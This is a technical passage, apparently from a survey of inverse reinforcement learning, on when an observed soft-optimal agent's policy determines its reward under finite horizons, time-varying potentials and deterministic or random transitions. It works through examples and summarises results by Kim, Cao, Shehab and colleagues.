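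Advantage functions also provide a test of equivalence. Skalse and Abate show that two rewards differ by shaping and S'-redistribution exactly when they give the same advantage function for a given policy, and the choice of policy doesn't matter. One could, for example, compute the uniformly random policy's advantages under each reward and compare them, without searching for a potential that turns one reward into the other.

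Immediate rewards are harder to compare. For two actions a and b in the same state, the formula for compatible rewards gives

f(s,a) − f(s,b) = λ log(π(a|s)/π(b|s)) − γ(E_a[v(s')] − E_b[v(s')]),

where E_a and E_b are averages over the next states that follow each action. If the two actions have the same transition probabilities, as when a commuter chooses between two seats on the same bus, the last term is zero and the policy determines the difference. Otherwise, the observer would need to know v.

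Comparisons between different states always depend on v. Take an action a in state s and an action b in another state t. Raising v(s) by k, and leaving v the same elsewhere, increases f(s,a) − f(t,b) by

k(1 − γT(s|s,a) + γT(s|t,b)),

which is at least (1 − γ)k when k is positive. Since k can be any number, positive or negative, some compatible reward gives the difference any chosen value. An observer therefore can't conclude from behavior alone that an agent finds one state more rewarding than another, even if it spends nearly all its time there.

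Individual trajectories pose a similar problem in random environments. The policy determines the expected reward from taking the bus relative to other options, but not whether a punctual trip is better than a late one. Comparisons between completed trajectories can provide that information. Skalse and colleagues consider a person who chooses between two such trajectories according to the softmax rule, with their total rewards as the payoffs. Perfect knowledge of these choice probabilities rules out S'-redistribution on transitions that can occur, because the person knows the outcomes when judging them. The reward can still vary by potential shaping if the potential is equal in all starting states. If the person can also compare a single step with an empty trajectory, whose total reward is zero, the probabilities determine the exact reward for every possible transition.

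## Finite horizons and potentials that change with time

Many tasks end after a fixed number of steps. A physician might plan six months of treatment, and a worker might have twenty years left until retirement. If a task ends after T steps, a soft-optimal agent's policy generally depends on the time left, even if its reward never changes. An action that leads to a valuable state is worth less when the agent has little time to benefit from being there. (T on its own stands for the number of steps, while T(s'|s,a) still stands for the transition probabilities.)

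For example, suppose an agent moves between two states, A and B, and at each step can stay or switch. The reward is 2 for staying in A, 0 for leaving A, 0 for staying in B, and −1 for switching from B to A. Let λ = 1 and γ = 1. With one step left, only the immediate rewards matter, and an agent in B switches with probability 0.27. With two steps left, it switches with probability 0.69, because it can then stay in A and collect 2.

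The observer therefore needs a separate policy π_t for each time t. Cao and colleagues point out that estimating these policies takes many runs of the task instead of one long run, since each run contains only one action at each time.

### Working backward from the end

Let the reward f(t,s,a) depend on time, and let g(s) be a terminal reward for ending the task in state s. The agent acts at times 0, 1, …, T − 1. Its soft values follow from a recursion that starts at the end:

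V_T(s) = g(s),

Q_t(s,a) = f(t,s,a) + γE[V_{t+1}(s')],

V_t(s) = λ log Σ_a exp(Q_t(s,a)/λ).

The policy is π_t(a|s) = exp((Q_t(s,a) − V_t(s))/λ), as before. Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives the finite-horizon version of the theorem. For any policy with full support and any function v(t,s) with v(T,·) = g, exactly one reward has that policy as its soft-optimal policy and v as its soft value function:

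f(t,s,a) = λ log π_t(a|s) + v(t,s) − γE[v(t+1,s')].

Backward induction shows that this reward has the right soft values. At the final time, V_T = g = v(T,·). If V_{t+1} = v(t+1,·), the same substitution as in the infinite-horizon proof gives V_t = v(t,·), so the equality holds at every time from T back to 0.

This argument does not require γ < 1. With an infinite horizon, V appears on both sides of the soft Bellman equation, and discounting guarantees a single solution. If γ were 1, adding a constant to any solution would give another. With a finite horizon, the terminal reward fixes the last value and each earlier V_t depends only on V_{t+1}, so the solution is unique even when γ = 1. The sum of T rewards is also finite without discounting.

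The earlier count of unknowns applies at each of the T steps, which leaves T|S| degrees of freedom in the reward. In a task with 50 steps, 25 states and 5 actions, the reward has 6,250 entries and 1,250 degrees of freedom remain. If the observer doesn't know g either, |S| more remain, which brings the total to 1,275. The agent takes no action at time T, so its behavior provides no separate information about g. The observer can't tell whether the agent wants to finish in a certain state or gets a reward for the last action that takes it there.

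Adding a constant to every reward at a given time is a simple case of this freedom. It never changes behavior, because every run includes that time whatever the agent does. In the earlier example, by contrast, the agent could end the episode by leaving the room, so a constant reward gave it a reason to stay.

### A two-step example

In the two-state example, T = 2 and g = 0. At the last step, the action values are just the rewards, so

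V_1(A) = log(e² + e⁰) = 2.127 and V_1(B) = log(e⁰ + e⁻¹) = 0.313.

At the first step in B, staying is worth 0 + 0.313 = 0.313 and switching is worth −1 + 2.127 = 1.127. The log-sum-exp of these is V_0(B) = 1.494, and the probability of switching is exp(1.127 − 1.494) = 0.69. The same calculation for A gives V_0(A) = 4.149.

Suppose an observer knows the policy and that g = 0, but not the rewards. The observer can then choose v(0,A), v(0,B), v(1,A) and v(1,B) freely. Setting all four to zero makes the rewards equal to the logarithms of the probabilities, while using the agent's actual soft values recovers the true rewards.

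| Action | Probability, first step | Probability, last step | Reward if v = 0, first step | Reward if v = 0, last step | True reward, both steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stay in A | 0.978 | 0.881 | −0.022 | −0.127 | 2 |
| Switch from A to B | 0.022 | 0.119 | −3.835 | −2.127 | 0 |
| Stay in B | 0.307 | 0.731 | −1.181 | −0.313 | 0 |
| Switch from B to A | 0.693 | 0.269 | −0.367 | −1.313 | −1 |

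For instance, the true reward for switching from B at the first step is −0.367 + 1.494 − 2.127 = −1. Both sets of rewards fit the policy exactly, but only one stays the same over time. Other choices of v move rewards between the steps. Raising v(1,A) by 1 adds 1 to both last-step rewards in A and subtracts 1 from the first-step rewards of the two actions that lead to A.

A wrong terminal reward has a similar effect. If the observer believed that g(A) = 3, they would infer a reward of −4 instead of −1 for switching from B at the last step, and the inferred reward would fit the policy equally well.

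### Transition probabilities that change with time

The environment's transition probabilities can also change during the task. For example, a bus might get a commuter home with probability 0.75 by day and 0.25 at night. The formula still holds if each expectation uses the probabilities for that time, and the number of free values stays the same.

*Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* proves a general version of this result, without discounting. Write E_t for the average over next states at time t. A change u in the reward is a shaping term if there are functions ψ_t of the state such that

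u_t(s,a) = ψ_t(s) − E_t[ψ_{t+1}(s')], with ψ_{T+1} = 0.

Here the agent acts at times 1 to T, so ψ_{T+1} applies to the state after the last action. The function ψ is the negative of the potential Φ.

A reward change u is a shaping term exactly when its advantage, computed without entropy bonuses, is zero under every policy. If a shaping term is the agent's only reward, the last action earns ψ_T(s), whichever action it is. One step earlier, an action earns ψ_{T−1}(s) − E_{T−1}[ψ_T(s')] and leads to an expected future reward of E_{T−1}[ψ_T(s')], for a total of ψ_{T−1}(s). By the same argument at each earlier step, every action at time t has value ψ_t(s), whatever the agent does later.

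Conversely, suppose a reward change has zero advantage under some policy for every time, state and action. Then Q_t(s,a) = V_t(s), and the definition of Q gives

u_t(s,a) = V_t(s) − E_t[V_{t+1}(s')].

This is a shaping term with ψ = V, and V_{T+1} = 0 because no rewards follow the last action. Checking a single policy is therefore enough, as with the earlier advantage test.

The same paper proves that adding u to a reward leaves the soft-optimal policy unchanged exactly when u is a shaping term. The argument is the same as for an infinite horizon, with the difference between the two soft value functions as ψ. (With continuous actions, the theorem compares probability densities.)

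In the bus example, if being at home has a potential Φ of 10 and every other state has a potential of 0, shaping adds 7.5 to the reward for taking the bus by day but only 2.5 at night. An observer who also used the daytime probability at night would add 5 too much, and the shaped reward would no longer fit the commuter's behavior. For a reward R(s,a,s') that depends on the next state, the observer could add the potential of the state that follows, without knowing the probabilities.

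### The potential after the last step

The condition ψ_{T+1} = 0 keeps shaping from adding a new terminal reward. With potentials Φ_t and actions at times 0 to T − 1, the discounted shaping terms along a path again cancel except at the two ends, leaving γ^TΦ_T(s_T) − Φ_0(s_0).

The agent can't change Φ_0(s_0), but it can influence its final state, so if Φ_T varies between states, it has a reason to finish where Φ_T is higher. In the two-state example, let Φ_T be 3 in A and 0 in B, with all earlier potentials zero. The last-step reward for switching from B then rises from −1 to 2, which raises the probability of switching from 0.27 to 0.88.

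Subtracting Φ_T from the terminal reward cancels this effect. An observer who doesn't know g can therefore choose any Φ_T and adjust g to match, which accounts for the |S| additional unknowns. If g is known, it can't be adjusted this way.

A final potential that is the same in every state is harmless when the task always lasts T steps. *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026) gives the stricter condition used for infinite horizons, that the potential is zero in all terminal states. This condition matters when the agent can end an episode early and γ is below 1. With γ = 0.9 and a terminal potential of 10, the terminal potential adds 9 to the return if the episode ends after one step but only about 3.5 if it ends after ten, so the agent has an incentive to finish early.

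Researchers also use time-dependent potentials to train agents with known rewards. In *Dynamic Potential-Based Reward Shaping*, Devlin and Kudenko (2012) studied methods that revise the potential while the agent is learning. They proved that adding γΦ(s',t') − Φ(s,t) to the reward, where t and t' are the times at which the agent arrives in s and s', leaves the optimal policies unchanged even if the potential never converges. Some researchers had thought that the potential must converge before the agent's policy could. The finite-horizon theorem adds a converse for soft-optimal agents. In a given environment with a known terminal reward, no other change to f(t,s,a) preserves the policy.

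Devlin and Kudenko's proof cancels terms in an infinite sum, which requires some limit on how fast the potentials grow. Bahrpeyma (2026), in *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, adds the condition that the potentials are bounded. Without this bound, a potential such as γ^{−t}h(s) grows as fast as discounting shrinks it, so a reward of h(s) for the current state never fades. Bahrpeyma also warns against mixing old and new potentials when a training program reuses stored experience. The terms no longer cancel if the program updates the potential of the arrival state but not the departure state.

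### Rewards with few switches or few features

With T|S| free values, an observer needs a further assumption to choose a reward. In *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning with Sparsity and Rank Priors*, Shehab, Tercan and Ozay (2025) assume either that the reward changes only occasionally or that it combines a few features whose weights change over time. They set λ = 1 and g = 0, so the formula for compatible rewards becomes a set of linear equations in f and v. They then search among the solutions for the simplest reward.

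The first version of the problem minimizes the number of times t at which f(t+1,·,·) differs from f(t,·,·). In the two-step example, the rewards from v = 0 switch once, while the true rewards never do. Problems of this type are generally hard, but here a greedy algorithm finds an exact solution in polynomial time. Starting from the end of the task, it finds the longest interval over which a constant reward can explain the policy, then repeats the search on the time before that interval. It can locate each switch by binary search, so for k switches it solves on the order of k log T linear systems.

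The greedy approach works because an interval's maximum length doesn't depend on the soft values that follow it. Suppose a constant reward f explains the policy over an interval that ends with soft values w, and we want the interval to end with w' instead. Let D = w' − w and replace f with

f(s,a) + D(s) − γE[D(s')].

This reward is also constant over the interval. It raises the soft value by D(s) at every time and leaves the policy unchanged. Shehab and colleagues' proof of this step changes only the last reward in the interval, so the reward would no longer be constant. Using the time-independent potential D repairs the proof, and their theorem still holds. It also follows that a wrong guess about g changes the recovered rewards but not the number of switches.

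Shehab and colleagues tested the algorithm on a simulated 5-by-5 grid with five actions and 50 time steps. Each of ten random rewards switched five times. Given the exact policy, the algorithm found all the switch times. The researchers also estimated the policy from recorded trajectories and let each log-probability vary within an error margin. They scored the recovered switch times with the adjusted Rand index, which is 1 for a perfect match and averages 0 for random guesses:

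| Number of trajectories | Average number of switches found | Adjusted Rand index |
|---|---|---|
| Exact policy | 5.0 | 1.000 |
| 8,000,000 | 5.0 | 1.000 |
| 4,000,000 | 4.8 | 0.968 |
| 1,000,000 | 3.5 | 0.726 |
| 200,000 | 1.1 | 0.393 |

The algorithm needs so much data because the error margins can hide real changes in the reward. If visits are spread evenly over the 25 cells, the margin for an action with probability 0.2 is about 0.02 with 8 million trajectories but 0.14 with 200,000. The random changes at each switch were at most 0.1 to 0.4, so with less data a constant reward often fit the data on both sides of a switch. The algorithm never found more switches than there were.

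For the second version, Shehab and colleagues put the rewards for each time step in a column of a matrix. The rank of this matrix is the smallest number of features that can produce all the columns. Minimizing the rank is hard, so they minimize the sum of the matrix's singular values, a common substitute that makes the problem convex. Unlike the greedy algorithm, this method is not guaranteed to find the smallest number of features.

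In their experiment, the true reward had two features, one for being at home and one for being at a water source, with weights that drifted randomly. The method recovered both closely, although the researchers used the true features to align the results before comparing them. Some alignment was necessary because a policy determines the features only up to a change of basis at best.

They then tested whether the recovered reward could predict behavior in two new grids, one with barriers and one with "sticky" cells that were hard to leave. They computed the soft-optimal policy for the recovered reward in each grid and measured how well it predicted the actions of an agent with the true reward. A higher log-likelihood means better predictions:

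| Policy used for prediction | Grid with barriers | Grid with sticky cells |
|---|---|---|
| Soft-optimal for the true reward | −1.250 | −1.222 |
| Soft-optimal for the recovered reward | −1.252 | −1.244 |
| Copied from the original grid | −1.285 | −1.302 |
| From an earlier method for time-varying rewards | −1.355 | −1.278 |
| From a method that assumes a constant reward | −1.324 | −1.328 |

The recovered reward closed about 94% of the gap between copying the old policy and using the true reward in the first grid, and 73% in the second. The test favored the method because the true reward had only two features, as the method assumed. An observer can't confirm that assumption from the policy, because rewards with many more features always fit the policy equally well.

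## Deterministic environments and rewards that stay constant over time

With a finite horizon and rewards that can change at every step, the policy leaves T|S| values of the reward undetermined. It leaves much less undetermined if the reward stays the same throughout the task. In *Reward Identification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Kim, Shiragur and colleagues (2021) worked out when an observer can recover such a reward up to a single constant in deterministic environments. They started from the probabilities of whole trajectories instead of the soft Bellman equation. Cao and colleagues then extended the result to random environments.

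### The probability of a whole trajectory

In a deterministic environment, an agent that starts in a known state can choose its entire trajectory. A policy is then a way of choosing among trajectories at random, and the entropies of its individual choices add up, on average, to the entropy of that larger choice. The agent therefore faces the one-state problem from the background section, with trajectories τ in place of actions and total rewards r(τ) = Σ_t γ^t f(s_t,a_t) in place of payoffs. The softmax rule gives

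p(τ) = exp(r(τ)/λ) / Z,

where Z is the sum of exp(r(τ')/λ) over all feasible trajectories τ'.

Take the two-step task from the previous section, where the reward is 2 for staying in A, 0 for leaving A, 0 for staying in B and −1 for switching from B to A, with λ = γ = 1. An agent that starts in B has four possible trajectories:

| First action | Second action | Total reward | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
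| Stay in B | Stay in B | 0 | 0.225 |
| Stay in B | Switch to A | −1 | 0.083 |
| Switch to A | Stay in A | 1 | 0.610 |
| Switch to A | Switch to B | −1 | 0.083 |

The logarithm of 0.610/0.225 is 1, which is the difference between the total rewards of those two trajectories. An observer can compute every such difference from the probabilities, but not the totals themselves, because adding 5 to all four would leave the probabilities unchanged.

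Kim and colleagues call two rewards trajectory equivalent if their totals differ by the same amount on every feasible trajectory from a given starting state. They prove (Theorem 1) that in a deterministic environment with one starting state, any two rewards with the same soft-optimal behavior are trajectory equivalent, a property they call weak identifiability. This follows from setting the two formulas for p(τ) equal and taking logarithms, which gives a difference in total reward of λ(log Z₁ − log Z₂) for every trajectory. With several starting states, the same argument applies to each, though the constant can differ between them.

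Kim and colleagues discount rewards but not the entropy bonus, whereas Cao and colleagues discount both. Multiplying the reward at time t by γ^t while leaving the bonus unchanged has the same effect as raising the temperature from λ to λ/γ^t, so Kim and colleagues' agent acts more and more randomly. With γ = 0.9, its temperature nearly triples in ten steps.

If the bonus is discounted too, the formula for p(τ) no longer holds. The earlier identity for deterministic paths, applied to the whole task, takes its place:

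λ Σ_t γ^t log π_t(a_t|s_t) = r(τ) + γ^T g(s_T) − V_0(s_0).

If an observer knows the terminal reward g, the only unknowns here are r(τ) and V_0(s_0), and V_0(s_0) is the same for all trajectories from s_0. Weak identifiability therefore holds for both kinds of agent. The two models agree when γ = 1, but otherwise the same policy generally implies different rewards under each.

### From equal totals to shaping

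In a deterministic environment, trajectory equivalence is the same thing as time-dependent shaping. Let d_t(s,a) be the difference between two trajectory-equivalent rewards, which may change over time. Pick a state s that the agent can reach at time t, take one path to it, and continue that path in two different ways. The two complete trajectories have the same total difference, and they share the path to s, so the continuations must have the same difference as well. Call this common value W_t(s), discounted back to time t. Separating out the first step of a continuation gives

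W_t(s) = d_t(s,a) + γW_{t+1}(s'), with W_T = 0.

Setting Φ_t = −W_t turns this into

d_t(s,a) = γΦ_{t+1}(s') − Φ_t(s),

which is a shaping term whose final potential is zero. In the other direction, the shaping terms along any trajectory add up to −Φ_0(s_0), as before. In the two-step task, for example, the rewards that come from v = 0 give each of the four trajectories a total 1.494 lower than the true rewards do.

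Theorem 1 thus recovers the general finite-horizon formula, but only for the states that the agent can reach at each time, because trajectories contain no information about the others.

### Random environments

When transitions are random, many papers on IRL use a similar formula, in which a trajectory's probability is proportional to exp(r(τ)/λ) times the probabilities of its transitions. Kim and colleagues call this a common misconception and give a counterexample. In their environment, every action moves the agent to a uniformly random state. The reward is c + 10 in one state, x*, and c in all others, whatever the action. The agent can't influence where it goes, so its soft-optimal policy chooses all actions with equal probability. With γ = λ = 1, the formula would instead make a trajectory with one visit to x* about 22,000 times as likely as one with none.

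The agent would also choose uniformly if the reward were c everywhere. Weak identifiability therefore fails in this environment, because the two rewards lead to the same behavior but are not trajectory equivalent. Each visit to x* adds 10 to the total under one reward but not under the other.

The finite-horizon theorem still holds, because the two rewards differ by shaping once we average over next states. Suppose there are five states, γ = 1 and the agent acts at times 0 to T − 1. For each of these times, let

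Φ_t(s) = −2(T − 1 − t) − 10 if s = x*,

Φ_t(s) = −2(T − 1 − t) otherwise,

with Φ_T = 0. This potential is minus the extra reward that the agent can expect from time t onward, which is 10 if it is in x* now plus 10 × 1/5 = 2 for each later step. The average of Φ_{t+1} over next states is −2(T − 1 − t), so E[Φ_{t+1}(s')] − Φ_t(s) equals 10 in x* and 0 in every other state. That is exactly the difference between the two rewards.

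An identity in *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* shows what goes wrong with the trajectory formula. Without discounting, and for a given starting state, λ times the log-probability of the agent's actions equals the total reward, minus V_0(s_0), minus the sum of

V_{t+1}(s_{t+1}) − E[V_{t+1}(s_{t+1})]

over the transitions. This last sum measures luck, meaning how much better the agent's next states turned out than it could expect. It averages zero, and in a deterministic environment it is always zero. In the five-state example, arriving in x* counts as 8 units of good luck and arriving anywhere else as 2 units of bad luck. The luck term cancels the extra reward from visits to x*, which is why the agent's choices don't reflect that reward.

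Trajectory equivalence is therefore too fine a relation for random environments. It separates rewards that differ only in the values they assign to outcomes the agent can't control, even though no policy can reveal that difference. When rewards depend on the next state, those that differ by shaping count as equivalent, but those that differ by what Skalse and colleagues call S'-redistribution don't, even though it never changes behavior.

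If the reward can change over time, a single random transition before the last action breaks weak identifiability. Suppose an action at time t can lead to either x or y. Shaping with a potential of 1 in x at time t + 1, and 0 everywhere else, leaves the policy unchanged but lowers the total for trajectories through x by γ^{t+1} relative to those through y.

### What a deadline reveals about a constant reward

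Even when the reward f(s,a) is the same at every step, the agent's policy changes as the deadline approaches. If the observer knows the terminal reward, they can use these changes to distinguish immediate rewards from future ones.

At the last step, only the known terminal reward follows, so the policy determines the differences between the rewards for actions in the same state. Two rewards that stay constant over time and fit the policy can therefore differ only by an amount u(s) that is the same for all actions in s. With two steps left, the agent also considers where each action leads. If one action led to a higher average u than another, the two rewards would produce different policies, so the average of u over next states must be the same for every action. With three steps left, the average discounted sum of u over the next two steps must also be the same for every action, and so on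 back to the first step.

An alternative reward therefore fits only if the agent cannot change the total of u. If there are enough different ways for the agent to spend more time in one state and less in another, u has to be constant. An infinite-horizon agent doesn't provide this information, because it has no deadline and its policy stays the same over time.

Two steps are enough in the two-state task. At the last step, the agent stays in A with probability 0.881 and stays in B with probability 0.731. The log-ratios show that staying is worth 2 more than switching in A and 1 more in B. What remains unknown is how A compares with B. At the first step, the agent in B switches with probability 0.693 and stays with probability 0.307, so switching has an action value 0.814 higher than staying. Its immediate reward is 1 lower, so being in A at the last step must be worth 1.814 more than being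 in B. With V_1(B) = k, the four rewards are

- k + 1.687 for staying in A,
- k − 0.313 for switching from A to B,
- k − 0.313 for staying in B,
- k − 1.313 for switching from B to A.

Setting k = 0.313 gives the true rewards of 2, 0, 0 and −1. Other values of k add the same constant to all four, which leaves the policy unchanged.

The agent's first choice in A provides a second estimate of the same difference in value, also 1.814. If the two estimates disagreed, no constant reward could explain the policy. A policy can therefore rule out the constant-reward model, whereas with rewards that vary over time, or with an infinite horizon, every policy with full support fits some reward. Shehab, Aspeel and colleagues (2024) show in *Learning True Objectives* that, in general, a constant reward exists exactly when a certain system of linear equations has a solution.

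All of this depends on knowing the terminal reward g. If g is unknown, an observer can shape the reward with any time-independent potential and adjust g to match, as in the previous section. The new reward is also constant over time, so the reward again has all |S| degrees of freedom from the infinite-horizon case. Kim and colleagues assume that the terminal reward is zero, which may be wrong for an agent that cares where it is when the observation ends.

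The reward can change occasionally, as in the work of Shehab, Tercan and Ozay, if the observer knows when it changes and each stretch between changes is long enough to determine its own reward. The observer first recovers the reward for the final stretch. This also gives the soft values at the start of that stretch, up to a constant, which the observer can use as the terminal reward for the stretch before it.

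### Covering the domain graph

Kim and colleagues call a reward strongly identifiable if the policy determines f(s,a) up to a constant that is the same for all states and actions. To find out which environments allow this, they draw a domain graph, with a vertex for each state-action pair and an arrow from one pair to another if the second can directly follow the first.

The graph is T₀-coverable if, from some pair that the agent can start with, it can reach every pair in exactly T₀ moves. The word "exactly" matters, because reaching some pairs only after even numbers of moves and others only after odd numbers is not enough. Their Theorem 2 has two parts, both for strongly connected graphs, in which the agent can get from any pair to any other:

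- If the reward is weakly identifiable, the graph is T₀-coverable and the horizon is at least 2T₀, then the reward is strongly identifiable.
- If the reward is strongly identifiable, then it is weakly identifiable and the graph is coverable.

The horizon is the number of moves between pairs, so a horizon of 2T₀ includes 2T₀ + 1 actions. The first part also holds for graphs that are not strongly connected.

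A short argument explains the factor of two. Let d be the difference between two rewards with the same policy, and let v be the starting pair from which the agent can cover the graph. By weak identifiability, d has the same total on every trajectory from v. After T₀ or more moves the agent can be anywhere, so with a horizon of at least 2T₀ it can be back at v when T₀ moves remain, and also when T₀ − 1 moves remain. It follows that all paths of T₀ moves from v have the same total, D(T₀), and all paths of T₀ − 1 moves have the same total, D(T₀ − 1). Now take a path of T₀ moves from v to any pair w. Without its last pair, it is a path of T₀ − 1 moves, so

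D(T₀) = D(T₀ − 1) + γ^{T₀} d(w).

Neither total depends on w. Hence d(w) is the same for every pair, and the two rewards differ only by a constant.

Kim and colleagues prove that a strongly connected graph is coverable if and only if it is aperiodic, meaning that no whole number greater than 1 divides the length of every cycle. For instance, if cycles of 2 and 3 moves pass through a state, an agent can return to that state after any number of moves from 2 upward, but if the only cycles have 2 and 4 moves, it can return only after an even number. A strongly connected graph is aperiodic if the agent can stay put in at least one state, since that adds a cycle of length 1.

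This leads to two tests. For a strongly connected graph, the first test uses a 1977 algorithm by Eric Denardo to compute the greatest common divisor of all cycle lengths, and the graph passes if the answer is 1. Its running time and memory use are proportional to the number of arrows. A deterministic environment with 100 states and 5 actions has 500 vertices and 2,500 arrows, so the test takes almost no time.

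The second test works for any graph but gives only a sufficient condition. It raises the matrix of transition probabilities between vertices to the power |V|², where |V| is the number of vertices, and checks whether the agent can reach every vertex in exactly that many moves. With repeated squaring, this takes time of order |V|³ log |V| and memory of order |V|². For 500 vertices, the power is 250,000, which takes about 18 squarings.

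Both tests assume that the reward is weakly identifiable, which Theorem 1 guarantees only in deterministic environments. The assumption fails in the uniformly random environment. In that environment, any state-action pair can follow any other, so the graph passes both tests, but the policy is uniform whether or not the reward at x* is 10 higher.

Kim and colleagues illustrate their results with a neuroscientist who wants to infer what a mouse values from its path through a maze with cheese, scents and traps. They recommend a maze in which the mouse can stay still. This satisfies the condition on the graph, but the other conditions are harder to meet. The mouse's rewards would have to stay constant as it eats, and it would have to know when the trial ends and plan accordingly. If it acts as though the trial will never end, its policy doesn't change over time and the observer learns no more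 than in the infinite-horizon case.

### Alternating between two groups of states

Suppose an agent alternates between day states and night states at every step, so all cycles have even length. In a seven-step task that begins by day, the agent spends four steps in day states and three in night states, whatever it does. Adding 10 to every reward in the day states raises the total by 40 on every undiscounted trajectory, so it has no effect on behavior. An observer may be able to compare day states with one another, but can't tell whether the agent prefers day states to night states. A longer task doesn't help, because the number of steps in day states is still fixed in advance.

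Cao and colleagues describe the same failure with discounting. They add c to all rewards in one group and subtract c/γ from those in the next, so the changes cancel whenever the agent moves from the first group to the second. With a fixed horizon and a known starting group, any pair of constants works.

If the agent could sometimes have two days in a row, the number of days would depend on its choices, and we could tell from its policy whether it preferred them. Shehab, Aspeel and colleagues found this effect in a simulated 5-by-5 grid with a horizon of 15 steps. The agent's chosen move succeeded with probability 0.9, and otherwise the agent moved to a random neighboring cell or stayed where it was. The reward was strongly identifiable, but removing the chance of staying put made it unidentifiable. If we color the grid like a checkerboard, the agent then alternates between the two colors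 with every move.

Shehab, Aspeel and colleagues also tested two grids with barriers. In one, the agent started inside a strip of cells that it could leave but not re-enter. In the other, it started in a corner and had to travel up along a wall before it could go anywhere else. The reward was not strongly identifiable in either grid. The agent passes through the cells in the strip or along the wall at the beginning and never has to decide whether to return, so changes to the rewards there could leave the policy unchanged.

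Prior knowledge about the reward can make up for a barrier. In the grid with the wall, the researchers assumed that the reward was a weighted sum of the agent's distances to two landmarks, a burger restaurant and a charging station. The policy then determined the reward up to a constant for all four landmark placements they tried, and it also determined the constant for three of them. The constant remains free if, for example, the landmarks are in opposite corners, because the two distances add up to 8 in every cell.

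### Counting visits

In a deterministic environment, an observer can replace the graph with a matrix of visit counts. Each row represents a trajectory and records how many times it includes each state-action pair. When γ = 1, multiplying each count by that pair's reward and adding the results gives the trajectory's total reward. For a weakly identifiable reward and a single starting state, Kim and colleagues show that strong identifiability holds exactly when the matrix has rank |S||A|, its maximum, in which case the total rewards determine the reward for each pair.

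Cao and colleagues use a smaller matrix that also applies to random environments. They define two conditions for a starting state s₀ and a horizon of T actions:

- Full access: the agent can be in any state at time T − 1, when it takes its last action.
- Full action rank: the vectors of expected discounted visits to each state, one vector for every sequence of actions, have rank |S|.

Theorem 3 shows that full access at some horizon is necessary for recovering, up to a constant, a reward that stays the same over time. Without full access, there is a state the agent can't reach, a starting state it can't return to, or a set of groups of states that it cycles through, like day and night. Theorem 4 shows that full access and full action rank at the same horizon are together sufficient if the observer knows the terminal reward.

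The proof of Theorem 4 begins at the last step. Write v(s) for the unknown soft value V_{T−1}(s). The finite-horizon formula gives

f(s,a) = λ log π_{T−1}(a|s) + v(s) − γE[g(s')],

so v is the only unknown part of the reward. Substituting this into the equation for the previous step expresses V_{T−2} in terms of v and known quantities, whichever action we use. Repeating the substitution for a sequence of actions a₀, a₁, … back to the start gives

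V_0(s₀) = Σ_s n(s)v(s) + G,

where n(s) is the expected discounted number of visits to s under that sequence, and G is a number that the observer can compute from the policy, the terminal reward and the transition probabilities. Each sequence of actions supplies one such equation, and V_0(s₀) is the same in all of them. If the visit vectors have rank |S|, then choosing a value for V_0(s₀) determines v. Raising that value by c raises every v(s) by c(1 − γ)/(1 − γ^T), or by c/T if γ = 1, and this adds the same constant to every reward.

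### A three-state example

Cao and colleagues give an example with states A, B and C. From A the agent can go to B or C, from B it can go only to A, and from C only to B. It starts in A, with γ = 1 and a horizon of 7. The cycle through A and B has length 2, and the cycle through all three states has length 3, so the environment is aperiodic. They list four of the possible trajectories:

| States visited | Visits to A | Visits to B | Visits to C |
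|---|---|---|---|
| A, C, B, A, C, B, A | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| A, B, A, C, B, A, B | 3 | 3 | 1 |
| A, B, A, C, B, A, C | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| A, B, A, B, A, B, A | 4 | 3 | 0 |

The last states in the first three rows are A, B and C, which confirms full access. For the rank, take the first, second and fourth rows. Their determinant is

3(3·0 − 1·3) − 2(3·0 − 1·4) + 2(3·3 − 3·4) = −9 + 8 − 6 = −7.

This is not zero, so the rank is 3.

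We can reach the same conclusion by looking for an undetectable change in the reward. Suppose we add u(A), u(B) and u(C) to the rewards in the three states. The totals for the first two rows change by the same amount only if u(B) = u(C). Given that, the totals for the second and fourth rows change by the same amount only if u(A) = u(B), so the only undetectable changes are those that add the same constant in every state.

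With a horizon of 4, the agent visits A exactly twice on every trajectory, so an observer can't tell whether being in A is rewarding in itself. With a horizon of 5, the agent can visit A two or three times, and the visit vectors (3, 2, 0), (2, 2, 1) and (2, 1, 2) already have rank 3.

The general theorems require more steps than necessary here. Cao and colleagues prove that a horizon of d + RR' is enough in a deterministic environment if the starting state lies on two cycles whose lengths, R and R', have no common factor. Here d is the largest number of moves needed to reach any state. If the agent can stay in its starting state, a horizon of d + 1 is enough. With d = 1 and cycles of lengths 2 and 3, the horizon is 1 + 2 × 3 = 7. If B and C have one action each, the domain graph has four vertices and the agent needs at least five moves to cover it, so Theorem 2 of Kim and colleagues guarantees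 identification after ten moves, or 11 actions.

### Constant rewards in random environments

Cao and colleagues extend these horizon bounds to random environments where the agent has enough control. In each state, the number of actions with linearly independent transition probabilities must equal the number of possible next states. An observer can then combine the equations for different actions to isolate the value of each next state, as if the agent could choose it directly. The uniformly random environment fails this condition because all its actions have the same transition probabilities.

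The condition is sufficient but not necessary. In the noisy grid that Shehab, Aspeel and colleagues studied, an agent away from the edges has four actions and five possible next cells, yet the reward is strongly identifiable. Kim and colleagues had left open whether weak identifiability ever holds in random environments. It does in this grid, since strong identifiability implies it, but only because the reward is constant over time.

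Theorem 4 includes the converse claim that the reward stays ambiguous if there is full access without full action rank. This is correct for deterministic environments but not for all random ones. For example, an agent might start in a hub where every action takes it to a left or right room with equal probability. In either room it can stay, cross to the other room or return to the hub. Any sequence of actions fixed in advance leads to equal expected time in the two rooms, so the visit vectors have rank at most 2, one less than the number of states. But the agent can see which room it is in. With two steps left, its choice between staying and crossing shows how the values of the two rooms compare, and its choice between staying and returning shows how the room's value compares with the hub's. Three steps are enough to determine the reward up to a constant. The visit vectors don't capture this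 because they describe only plans that don't depend on where the agent ends up.

Shehab, Aspeel and colleagues avoid the problem by writing one equation for every action in every state that the agent can reach at each time. The reward is strongly identifiable exactly when the solutions to these equations differ only by a constant. This test is also much faster than checking full action rank, because the number of action sequences grows exponentially with the horizon. For their grid, with four actions and 15 steps, full action rank involves 4¹⁴ sequences, or about 268 million, while their test needs at most 1,500 linear equations in 475 unknowns.

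Cao and colleagues add in the published version of their paper that their result for random environments addresses a concern that the economists Thierry Magnac and David Thesmar raised in 2002. In sufficiently rich decision problems, a finite horizon and a reward that stays constant over time are enough for identification.

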